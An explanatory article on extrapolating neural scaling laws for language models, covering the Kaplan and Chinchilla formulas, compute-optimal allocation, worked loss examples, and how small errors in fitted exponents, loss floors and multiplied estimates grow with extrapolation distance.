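# Extrapolating AI scaling laws, and how small errors in their constants grow

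## What a scaling law says and how it is extended to larger compute

A neural scaling law is an equation that relates an AI model's performance to its size, the amount of data it is trained on and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers obtain it by training a series of small models and fitting a curve to the results. AI developers extend the curve to plan models a hundred or more times as expensive as those in the series, because they can usually afford to train the largest model only once. Forecasters extend it further to predict future capabilities and when they will arrive.

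Most of this work concerns language models, which are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text that was not in its training data, so lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.58 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens.

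The other side of the equation has three quantities. $N$ is the number of parameters, the numbers in the model that training adjusts. $D$ is the number of tokens the model reads in training. *Training compute*, $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, and it is roughly $6ND$. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, adds about four more operations per parameter.

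That approximation and much of the field's vocabulary come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). The researchers, mainly at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of each of $N$, $D$ and $C$, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models, with $N$ growing as $C^{0.73}$.

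Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted scaling laws to over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that $N$ and $D$ should grow in roughly equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. The two groups reached different conclusions largely because they trained their small models differently and counted the parameters differently.

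### The two forms

The simpler form treats compute as the only input:

$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-\gamma}$$

$E$ is the *floor*, the loss that, according to the fit, no amount of scaling will remove. The *excess loss* is $L - E$, the loss above the floor, and it forms a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. The *exponent* $\gamma$ sets how steeply the line falls, and the *coefficient* $k$ sets its height. A training method with a lower coefficient has the same percentage advantage in excess loss at every budget, while a larger exponent gives a percentage advantage that grows with the budget.

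The second form, from Hoffmann and colleagues, keeps model size and data apart:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ should correspond to the entropy of natural text, which is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only $D$ tokens. $A$ and $B$ are coefficients, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are exponents.

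### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. (When Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, repeated the fit on partly reconstructed data they could not recover these values, but the arithmetic works the same way with any set.)

Take a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, so that $C = 1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. Then $N^{0.34}$ is about 1,148, and the parameter term is 406.4/1,148, or 0.354. $D^{0.28}$ is about 766, which makes the data term 0.536. Adding the floor gives a loss of 2.580. Now raise compute a hundredfold by multiplying $N$ and $D$ by ten each, and then do it again:

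| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.69 | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.580 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.69 | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.133 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.69 | 0.074 | 0.148 | 1.912 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.447, of which 0.192 (43%) comes from the parameter term and 0.255 (57%) from the data term. The second lowers it by only 0.22, because the floor stays fixed and each hundredfold increase roughly halves the loss above it.

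The floor also makes the whole loss fall with a smaller exponent than the excess loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their power laws to the whole loss without a floor and got a compute exponent of about 0.05. In the table, the local exponent of the whole loss is about 0.05 at the first budget and about 0.03 at the second, while the exponent of the excess loss stays near 0.15. So exponents from fits with and without a floor measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their power laws must eventually level off, since natural language has non-zero entropy.

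### How to split a compute budget

Using all of the first hundredfold increase in compute on parameters, with $D$ still at 20 billion, would give a loss of 2.30, and using it all on data would give 2.19. Both are worse than 2.13, because the other term in the formula does not shrink. The best split for a given compute budget is called the *compute-optimal allocation*. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives it from the formula step by step, using a little calculus.

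Fix $C$, write $D = C/(6N)$, substitute this into $L(N,D)$, and set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero. After multiplying through by $N$ the condition is

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

In other words, at the optimum a 1% increase in parameters and a 1% increase in data buy the same reduction in loss. Putting $D = C/(6N)$ back in and solving for $N$ gives

$$N_{opt} \propto C^{a}, \quad D_{opt} \propto C^{b}, \quad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \quad b = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

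The exponents swap places because the quantity whose loss term shrinks more slowly has to grow faster. With the published constants, $a$ is 0.45 and $b$ is 0.55, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates these values. Hoffmann and colleagues report 0.46 and 0.54 for the same fit, a difference small enough to come from rounding. The ratio of tokens to parameters grows as $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, the ratio would be constant, which is the basis for the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. With $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, it rises by about half for every hundredfold increase in compute.

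Along this optimal path both penalty terms shrink at the same rate, so the excess loss follows the simpler form, with

$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.62} \approx 0.15$$

This exponent is small, so ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the excess loss. Halving the excess requires multiplying compute by $2^{1/\gamma}$, a relation that *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives for any such law. Here that factor is roughly 90. Because the exponent is small, lowering the coefficient $k$ by 10% reduces the excess about as much as doubling the compute.

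### From small runs to a large one

Extrapolation starts with a recipe, which covers the model design, the dataset, the way of cutting text into tokens, the optimizer, and rules for how settings change with size. One such setting is the length of the schedule that lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) during training. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the run noticeably worsened the result. If a bad setting worsens small runs but not large ones, the difference will look like an effect of scale in the fit.

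The developer then uses that recipe for a series of small training runs at increasing scale. In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and trained models of various sizes at each, so that the lowest point on each budget's loss curve gave the best size. Few groups have enough compute for this. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers and found that most of those reporting the number of data points behind a fit used fewer than 50, and that most papers trained no model above 1 billion parameters. The runs needed also depend on the form of the law. As *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) points out, fitting $L(C)$ takes only the best loss at each budget, whereas $L(N,D)$ requires near-optimal losses across a broad grid of sizes and token counts.

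A computer then searches for the values of $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that bring predicted losses closest to observed ones. The error measure usually limits the influence of outliers, and the search is usually run from many starting points because it can settle on a poor solution. A careful developer leaves the largest of the small runs out of the fit and uses them to test its predictions.

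The last step is to put the planned $N$ and $D$ into the fitted equation and calculate the loss. The *extrapolation ratio*, which measures how far this prediction goes beyond the evidence, is the compute of the predicted run divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit. Gopher and Chinchilla had the same compute budget, $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so projecting the best model size for it from the nine fixed budgets meant an extrapolation ratio of about 190. Li and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how large the ratio can be before a law stops being accurate.

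### Three uses that need different accuracy

The most forgiving use is planning a single training run, at least when the question is how to divide the budget. The valley around the best model size is shallow. With the published constants, the optimum at $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP is about 5.6 billion parameters and 360 billion tokens, rather than the 10 billion and 200 billion in the table, yet the two losses differ by only 0.007. A developer can get the size wrong by a factor of nearly two and hardly notice. (Many depart from the optimum on purpose: it minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget, and a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards.)

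Predicting the run's loss with the same equation is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) notes that the Chinchilla formula was meant for choosing the ratio of $N$ to $D$. In the paper's tests on runs held out of the fit, the formula's loss predictions got worse as the gap in compute between those runs and the fitted ones widened.

To compare two methods, researchers fit a curve to each and predict which will have the lower loss at full scale. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) did this for ordinary language models and for diffusion models, which generate text by refining many tokens at once. The exponents were similar, but the best diffusion configurations used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule prescribes. When exponents are that close, small differences between them determine whether the curves cross and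 at what compute. Suppose a new method has 10% more excess loss than the old one at the largest compute tested, the same loss floor, and an exponent larger by 0.02. It overtakes the old method after a 120-fold increase in compute. If its exponent is larger by only 0.01, it needs a 14,000-fold increase. Comparing methods can therefore require knowing the exponents to the second decimal place, which is far more precision than choosing a model size requires.

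Forecasting the state of AI years ahead is the most demanding use of a scaling law. The extrapolation ratio is larger, and developers will change the recipe along the way. Zhao and Ren stress that an exponent describes one family of models over the range where it was measured. Forecasters of capabilities must also multiply in other estimates, such as how fast compute will grow, how much training methods will improve, and what a given loss means for useful work. An error in any of these shifts the predicted date.

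### Where the constants come from

Scaling laws are empirical, and extrapolating them is riskier because theory mostly does not supply their constants. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law and hoped for a deeper theory from which to derive them. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theoretical results for simpler networks and general optimization methods that suggested exponents near 1/2 for both terms, but the fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. The constants also depend on the training data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to runs on a web dataset called C4, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ constrained to be equal. This fit gave 0.35 for both exponents and a floor of about 1.87 instead of 1.69.

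Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) made some progress on the exponent for data in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They start from two measurable properties of a text collection: how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows, and how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. Without fitting any parameters, they predicted exponents of 0.185 for a set of simple stories and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles, and small models trained from scratch roughly matched both. But the effective context in the tests was a few tens of tokens, and the theory covers only the case where data is the limiting resource. It also does not determine the coefficients, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect may differ substantially between model designs.

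A forecaster therefore has to measure the constants and assume that they do not change. A *hidden constant* is a number or approximation that someone treats as fixed although it changes with scale, or grows with each step of an argument. The phrase has a narrower meaning in computer science, where it refers to the constant factors that big-O notation leaves out when describing how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input. PEGWiki's *Hidden constant factor* gives the example of two algorithms that take $n^2$ and $2n^2$ nanoseconds, which are both $O(n^2)$ although the second takes twice as long. Computer scientists leave the factor out to focus on the growth rate, as OpenDSA's *CS3 Data Structures & Algorithms* explains. That factor really is constant, whereas the constants in a scaling law can change with scale.

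The 6 in $C \approx 6ND$ changes slightly with model size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a full count of operations was 1.10 times $6ND$ for a model with 305 million parameters and 0.99 times $6ND$ for one with 6.8 billion, a difference too small to affect their analysis. Li and colleagues warn that the approximation may break down for models that read 128,000 to a million tokens at once, because $6ND$ leaves out the compute that grows with context length.

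## How a small error grows with distance and with the number of steps

The factor of 6 in $C \approx 6ND$ changes by about 11% between the two model sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues checked. An 11% error in compute changes the predicted excess loss by less than 2%, but an 11% error in excess loss is equivalent to a twofold error in compute. How much an error matters therefore depends on where it enters the calculation and what happens to it afterwards.

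### Errors in the exponent

Suppose that a developer's curve passes exactly through the largest of the small runs, but the true exponent is smaller than the fitted $\gamma$ by an amount $\delta$. For a run with $r$ times as much compute, the curve predicts that excess loss will shrink by a factor of $r^{-\gamma}$. It really shrinks by $r^{-(\gamma-\delta)}$. Dividing one by the other gives the error:

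$$\frac{\text{actual excess loss}}{\text{predicted excess loss}} = r^{\delta}$$

An extrapolation ratio of 300 and an exponent error of 0.02 give a factor of $300^{0.02} \approx 1.12$, so the excess loss is 12% higher than predicted.

That sounds tolerable until one converts it into compute. Excess loss is proportional to $C^{-\gamma}$, so compute is proportional to excess loss raised to the power $-1/\gamma$, and an error by a factor $f$ in excess loss corresponds to a factor $f^{1/\gamma}$ in compute. Putting $r^{\delta}$ in place of $f$ gives

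$$\text{error in compute} = r^{\delta/\gamma}$$

The published Chinchilla constants give $\gamma \approx 0.154$, which makes $1/\gamma$ about 6.5 and the error in this example a factor of about 2.1. The developer has paid for the large run and got the loss that the curve predicted for less than half the compute. (Reaching the loss originally predicted would take about 2.3 times the planned compute, slightly more than 2.1, because the true curve is flatter than the fitted one.)

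| Extrapolation ratio | Excess loss, exponent off by 0.01 | Compute, exponent off by 0.01 | Excess loss, exponent off by 0.02 | Compute, exponent off by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1.2× | 5% | 1.3× |
| 300 | 6% | 1.4× | 12% | 2.1× |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1.8× | 20% | 3.3× |
| 1,000,000 | 15% | 2.5× | 32% | 6.0× |

The logarithm of the error in excess loss is $\delta \ln r$, which is why Zhao and Ren say a forecast's uncertainty grows with logarithmic distance from the small runs.

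These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume that the curve is exactly right at the largest run. A line fitted to many runs pivots near the middle of the data. The nine fixed compute budgets of Hoffmann and colleagues span a factor of 500, so their middle on a logarithmic scale is roughly 22 times below the largest. A 300-fold extrapolation beyond the largest budget therefore covers a ratio of about 6,700 from the middle. Over that distance, the same exponent error of 0.02 produces an error of 19% in excess loss and a factor of about 3.1 in compute.

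One bad run is enough to tilt the line. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the exact formula for the simplest case, in which the fit is a straight line on logarithmic axes. With $K$ runs at log-scales $u_1, \ldots, u_K$, whose average is $\bar{u}$, an error $\epsilon$ in the logarithm of run $j$'s loss shifts the logarithm of the loss predicted at $u_\star$ by $h_j\epsilon$, where

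$$h_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(u_\star - \bar{u})(u_j - \bar{u})}{\sum_k (u_k - \bar{u})^2}$$

When the floor is known, the same formula applies to excess loss. Take five runs, measure the excess loss of one of them 3% too high, and extrapolate 300-fold beyond the largest. The predicted excess loss changes as follows:

| Run with the 3% error | Each budget 10 times the last | Each budget 2 times the last |
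|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −2% | −5% |
| Middle | +0.6% | +0.6% |
| Largest | +3% | +7% |

Errors in the smallest and largest runs affect the forecast most, especially when the runs span a narrow range of budgets. With budgets only a factor of two apart, the 3% error in the largest run becomes a 7% error in the forecast, equivalent to a factor of about 1.5 in compute. The same error in the smallest run shifts the forecast in the opposite direction, because a small model that looks worse than it should makes the line steeper and the forecast too optimistic.

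### Errors in the floor

A wrong floor shifts the predicted loss by the same amount at every budget. The excess loss keeps shrinking, though, so the shift matters more and more. Take the Chinchilla constants again, and suppose that both power-law terms are right but the true floor is 1.74 instead of 1.69:

| Compute (FLOP) | Predicted excess loss | Floor error as a share of it | Equivalent error in compute |
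|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.890 | 6% | 1.4× |
| 1.2 × 10²² | 0.443 | 11% | 2.0× |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.222 | 23% | 3.8× |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.111 | 45% | 11× |

Anyone looking only at the total loss would miss this, because at $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP the predicted loss is 1.91, and an error of 0.05 is less than 3% of it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which the floor makes up nearly all of the predicted loss, so every way of training looks equally good and the law no longer helps choose between them.

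*Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a law that calculates both the loss floor and the data term from an estimated property of the text collection. In its example, a 10% error in that property changes the data term by about 1.9% and the floor by 0.141. Adding training data shrinks the absolute error in the data term but does not change the error in the floor. For the $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP model in the table, 0.141 would be 64% of the excess loss.

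A floor that is too low usually makes the fitted exponent too low as well, because the curve still has to pass near the small runs. In the worked example, the losses at the first two budgets were 2.580 and 2.133. A curve through both points with the floor at 1.50 instead of 1.69 has an exponent of about 0.12 instead of 0.15. The two errors partly offset each other at first, so the predicted loss is only 0.04 too low at 100 times the second budget and 0.08 too low at 10,000 times. As the budget grows further, the gap approaches 0.19, the full error in the floor.

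*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six models from the public Pythia series and found that leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. The paper warns that subtracting the floor first and fitting a straight line to what remains requires an extremely accurate value for the floor, which is often available only from the fit itself. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues that a fitted floor does not measure the true floor. When it fitted a standard form to curves whose floor was exactly zero, the share assigned to the floor ranged from 0.01 to 0.98, depending on the shape of the curve.

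Lourie and colleagues compared two designs of the transformer, the usual architecture for language models, that differ in whether the layers that keep the network's internal numbers in a steady range come before or after each main block. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the "after" design appeared to win eventually, at sizes beyond those tested. When they fitted a shared floor, the "before" design stayed ahead. They preferred "before", partly because it did better near the data, where both fits were reliable. They also compared independent samples of runs and found that the fits agreed near the data but their floors varied widely. A comparison extrapolated far enough therefore depends on the difference between two poorly known floors.

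### A multiplier that depends on scale

Sometimes the measurement is exact and the forecast is still wrong, because the measured quantity changes with scale. Suppose that a new training method matches the old one with a third of the compute. Its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for a given performance, is then exactly 3 at that budget. To find the gain elsewhere, let the two methods share a floor and have excess losses $k_{old}C^{-\gamma_{old}}$ and $k_{new}C^{-\gamma_{new}}$. Set the two equal, solve for the compute that the old method needs to match the new one, and divide by the compute that the new one uses. At $r$ times the original budget this gives

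$$\text{gain}(rC) = \text{gain}(C) \times r^{(\gamma_{new}-\gamma_{old})/\gamma_{old}}$$

The formula for exponent error also applies when two methods have different exponents. If the old method's exponent is 0.154 and the new one's is 0.02 lower, the gain from the new method falls from 3 to 1.4 after a 300-fold increase in compute. After a 10,000-fold increase, the gain is 0.9, so the new method is worse than the old one. If the new exponent is 0.02 higher, the gain rises to 6.3 after a 300-fold increase and to about 10 after a 10,000-fold increase.

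Anyone who applies a measured gain of 3 to a larger budget is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the exponents are equal. Repeating the measurement at the original budget cannot show whether that assumption is wrong, because repetition reduces only random error. Measuring the gain at two or three widely separated budgets can. Some measured gains from better algorithms do depend on scale.

Tuning effort is another multiplier of this kind. Lourie and colleagues sampled training settings at random and found that 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include at least one such setting 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% of the time at the larger. A developer who learned on the larger models that four tries usually suffice, and then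 used four tries for every model in the series, would make the smallest runs look worse than they should. This would make the forecast more optimistic, as the table of five runs shows.

Meyer (2013), in *Asymptotic Blunders*, a set of MIT lecture slides, warns students about a similar mistake, the false result that $1 + 2 + \cdots + n$ is $O(n)$. The flawed proof treats each number in the sum as a constant, which is $O(1)$, and adds $n$ of them to get $O(n)$. The true sum is $n(n+1)/2$. For $n = 1{,}000$ that is 500,500, so the supposed constants average about 500, and that average grows with $n$.

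### Steps that each hide a little growth

A constant can also grow in the course of an argument, and this is harder to spot because each step looks correct. Algorithms courses use merge sort as the standard example. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. If merging takes $n$ operations, the running time is

$$T(n) = 2\,T(n/2) + n$$

and the correct growth rate is $n \log n$. The following argument seems to prove that it is only $O(n)$:

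1. Assume that the claim holds for lists half as long, so that $T(n/2) \le c\,(n/2)$ for some constant $c$.
2. Substitute this into the equation: $T(n) \le 2c\,(n/2) + n = (c+1)\,n$.
3. Since $c+1$ is also a constant, $T(n)$ is $O(n)$, and by induction this holds for every $n$.

The mistake is in the last step. $O(n)$ requires one constant that works for every $n$, but here the constant grows by one each time the list doubles. *Notes on Lecture 7* (Vigneron, 2020) shows by unrolling the steps that the constant goes from $c$ to $c+1$ to $c+2$, reaching $c + \log_2 n$ after $\log_2 n$ doublings. If $T(1) = 1$, a list of about a million items ($2^{20}$) takes $21n$ operations, although no single doubling added more than one to the constant.

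Vigneron advises writing out the constants within a proof and using $O$ notation only for the final result. The original conclusion was too strong, but with the constants written out, the same steps correctly prove that the running time is at most proportional to $n \log n$.

The constant in merge sort grows by addition, but in a problem from Meyer and Chlipala's *In-Class Problems Week 10, Mon* (2015), the constant doubles at each step. The problem concerns the false claim that $2^n$ is $O(1)$. The argument is that if $2^n \le c$ for some constant $c$, then $2^{n+1} \le 2c$, and $2c$ is also a constant. After 20 steps, the constant has grown by a factor of more than a million.

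Forecasts resemble this second case more than the first, because forecasters usually multiply their estimates. The table compares a constant that starts at 1 and gains 1 at each step with a product in which every factor is too high by 10% or 20%:

| Steps | Adding 1 each time | 10% too high each time | 20% too high each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1.6× | 2.5× |
| 20 | 21 | 6.7× | 38× |
| 40 | 41 | 45× | 1,470× |

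Multiplied errors look harmless over a few steps, which makes them easy to overlook. Underestimates compound slightly worse than overestimates of the same percentage. If every factor is 10% too low, the product after 20 steps is too low by a factor of about 8. If all 20 factors err in the same direction, each has to be accurate to about 3.5% to keep the product within a factor of two of the true value.

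Extrapolation distance can also be counted in steps, each a tenfold increase in compute. An exponent error of 0.02 multiplies the error in excess loss by 1.047 at each step, and compounding this factor gives the values in the table of extrapolation ratios.

### Independent and shared errors

If each of the twenty factors is as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors are independent, many of the errors cancel. All twenty will be 10% too high only if something biases them all upward.

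Suppose an estimate is the product of six factors, each uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is a doubling or a halving. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt{6}$ times that of one factor, and the product is uncertain by a factor of $2^{\sqrt{6}}$, or about 5.5. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviations add instead, and the product is uncertain by a factor of $2^6 = 64$.

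Both rules are standard in measurement science. The international guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008) illustrates the difference with ten resistors of 1,000 ohms each, connected in series. A technician calibrates all ten against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms. Treating the errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the whole chain. The correct uncertainty is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten resistors in the same direction.

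Even partial dependence between the factors can greatly increase the combined uncertainty. If each pair of the six factors has a correlation of only 0.2, the combined uncertainty doubles from a factor of 5.5 to a factor of 11, and with a correlation of 0.5 it is a factor of 24. Independent errors partly cancel, so 20 independent factors with a typical error of 10% combine to a factor of only about 1.5, and with a typical error of 20% to about 2.3. If all the errors went in the same direction, the results would be 6.7 and 38. This partial cancellation is why a rough estimate built from many guessed quantities is often closer to the truth than its worst guess. Dependence also matters when forecasters multiply probabilities.

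An error shared by all the measurements can cancel in a comparison. If a developer's count of operations is 10% too low at every model size, the mistake changes only the fitted coefficient, and predictions made with the same count are unaffected. The exponent changes only if the percentage error varies with model size. An error in the floor can greatly change individual exponents while leaving the ratio between them about the same. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models trained on text and images, deliberately lowered the assumed floors, and every fitted exponent fell. Yet even with the floors cut to 5% of their fitted values, one design's exponent on mixed text and images was 0.144, still about twice the text exponent of 0.073.

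In a product of powers, each factor's relative error contributes to the relative error of the result in proportion to the factor's exponent, according to JCGM. Because the exponent in a scaling law is small, a relative error in compute leads to a smaller relative error in the excess loss calculated from it, while a relative error in excess loss leads to a larger one when calculating compute.

When several factors share a source of error, JCGM treats that source as a separate input. If two corrections rely on the same thermometer, the analyst enters its calibration once, and the remaining errors in the two corrections are independent. A forecaster who uses one estimate of compute growth in four places can likewise write it as a single variable, change it, and see how much the conclusion changes.

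Measuring the loss partway through the extrapolation helps most, because it replaces the accumulated error with the measurement's own error. In the 300-fold extrapolation with an exponent error of 0.02, the developer could train one intermediate run at 17 times the compute of the largest small run and extrapolate from its measured loss, leaving only about another 17-fold to cover. Even with the same wrong exponent, the error in excess loss would fall from 12% to about 6%, and the error in compute from a factor of 2.1 to about 1.4.

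## Why the same training runs support different extrapolations

Extrapolating a scaling law requires first fitting its constants to a few dozen or a few hundred measured losses. Two fits can match the small runs about equally well, yet give estimates of the compute a large run needs to reach a given loss that differ by a factor of ten or more. Many papers nonetheless treat the fitting as routine.

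Hoffmann and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their training runs in three ways. In Approach 1, they trained models of fixed sizes on varying numbers of tokens. The other two, Approach 2 and Approach 3, became standard.

### Approach 2 and Approach 3

Approach 2 estimates only how the best model size and the best number of tokens grow with compute:

1. Choose several compute budgets. At each one, train models of different sizes, and give each model the number of tokens that uses up the budget, $D = C/(6N)$.
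2. For each budget, plot the loss against $\log N$. The smallest models have too few parameters and the largest see too little data, so the points form a valley. Fit a parabola, $L = p(\log N)^2 + q\log N + r$, and take its lowest point, $-q/(2p)$, as the logarithm of the best size.
3. Plot these best sizes against compute on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. Its slope is the exponent $a$ in $N_{opt} \propto C^{a}$, and its height gives the coefficient.

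Approach 2 needs only elementary least squares, which helps explain its popularity. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech and colleagues list Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among its users. But the method estimates neither the floor nor the two loss terms, so it cannot forecast the loss itself.

Approach 3 fits $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to all the runs at once:

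1. For a trial set of constants, calculate the loss that the formula predicts for every run, and take the difference between its logarithm and the logarithm of the observed loss.
2. Turn each difference into a penalty with the Huber function. The penalty grows with the square of the difference up to 0.001 (about 0.1% of the loss) and only linearly after that, so a few odd runs cannot dominate. The average penalty is the *fitting error*.
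3. Let an optimizer, usually one called L-BFGS, adjust the constants until the fitting error stops falling.
4. Repeat the search from many starting points and keep the constants with the lowest fitting error. The grid that Hoffmann and colleagues used has 4,500 starting points.

The extrapolation can depend on each of these choices, and readers often cannot check them. Czech and colleagues note that over half of the papers surveyed by Li and colleagues did not fully specify their optimizer, error measure or starting points.

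### Why the parabola's lowest point moves

The valley in Approach 2 is not really a parabola. Let $w = \ln(N/N_{opt})$ measure how far a model is from the best size at a fixed budget. Making the model $e^{w}$ times larger leaves it $e^{w}$ times fewer tokens, so

$$L = E + P\,e^{-\alpha w} + Q\,e^{\beta w}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the parameter term and the data term at the best size. The condition for the compute-optimal allocation says that $\alpha P = \beta Q$. Call this shared value $m$ and expand the exponentials around $w = 0$:

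$$L \approx L_{opt} + \frac{m(\alpha+\beta)}{2}\,w^2 - \frac{m(\alpha^2-\beta^2)}{6}\,w^3$$

A parabola can match the squared term but not the cubed one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the cubed term vanishes and the parabola's lowest point is in the right place. If $\alpha$ is larger, the valley is steeper on the small-model side, and a least-squares fit puts the parabola's lowest point too far towards the large models.

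The lowest point moves by about $0.11(\alpha-\beta)(\ln k)^2$ with fifteen evenly spaced sizes from $1/k$ to $k$ times the best one. For the published Chinchilla exponents and $k = 16$, this is 0.05, so the fitted size is about 5% too large and the number of tokens about 5% too small. Czech and colleagues simulated this case with noise-free losses and got an error of 5.1%, compared with 0.3% for $k = 2$.

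The shift does not depend on the compute budget, so every estimated best size is wrong by the same factor, and on logarithmic axes the line through them moves up without tilting. In the simulation, Approach 2 recovered the exponent to six decimal places but got the coefficient wrong, even though the data had no noise and every grid of sizes was centered on the true optimum. When the law's exponents were more unequal, at 0.465 and 0.155, the estimated token count was 23% too low.

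Another problem in real experiments is that nobody knows the best size before training the models, so a grid of sizes may sit mostly to one side of the valley. If the grid is off-center by the same factor at every budget, again only the coefficient is wrong. If it drifts further off-center as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong too, and the error grows with extrapolation distance. Narrow grids make this problem worse, although they reduce the error from unequal exponents. When Czech and colleagues combined both problems in the lopsided example, the predicted number of tokens was up to 35% off at 1,000 times the largest simulated budget.

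Czech and colleagues then looked for the effect in the runs behind Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, using losses read off a published figure. Their parabolas reproduced Meta's reported token exponent of 0.537. When extrapolated to $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, Approach 2 gives a token count about 60% higher than Approach 3 does from the same runs. If Approach 3 is right, training on that many tokens wastes 6.5% of the budget, meaning that a budget 6.5% smaller, divided well between parameters and tokens, would reach the same loss. They estimate that the waste would cost about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

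Unequal exponents explain little of this gap, since the two Llama 3 exponents are nearly the same. In a simulation with those exponents and deliberately drifting grids, only 0.2% of the budget was wasted. Nearly all of the gap closed once Czech and colleagues removed points far to one side of a valley and budgets where the valley was too flat to locate its lowest point. The 60% is also a difference between two fits, because nobody trained the alternative model. The valley is so shallow that a 60% error in tokens wastes as little as 6.5% of the compute.

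The same comparison on the Chinchilla runs showed a larger waste, 37.9% of the budget at Chinchilla's scale. Filtering the runs reduced the waste to 12.5%.

### What went wrong in the Chinchilla fit

Approach 3 avoids the parabola but depends on a good search, and the best-known application of it had a bad one. Hoffmann and colleagues did not release their losses as a table. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs from a figure in which the color of each dot gave the loss, to a precision of about 0.01. They dropped five runs with extreme losses and refitted the formula to the other 240:

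| Constant | Published, before rounding | Refitted | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

One error came from rounding. The paper gives $\beta$ as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. The difference of 0.0049 matters because $\beta$ is the exponent of a very large number. For a dataset of $10^{11}$ tokens, rounding multiplies the data term by $(10^{11})^{0.0049}$, an increase of about 13%. In the worked example with 20 billion tokens, using the unrounded exponent lowers the data term from 0.536 to 0.477. Rounding accounted for most of the visible mismatch between the published law and the runs.

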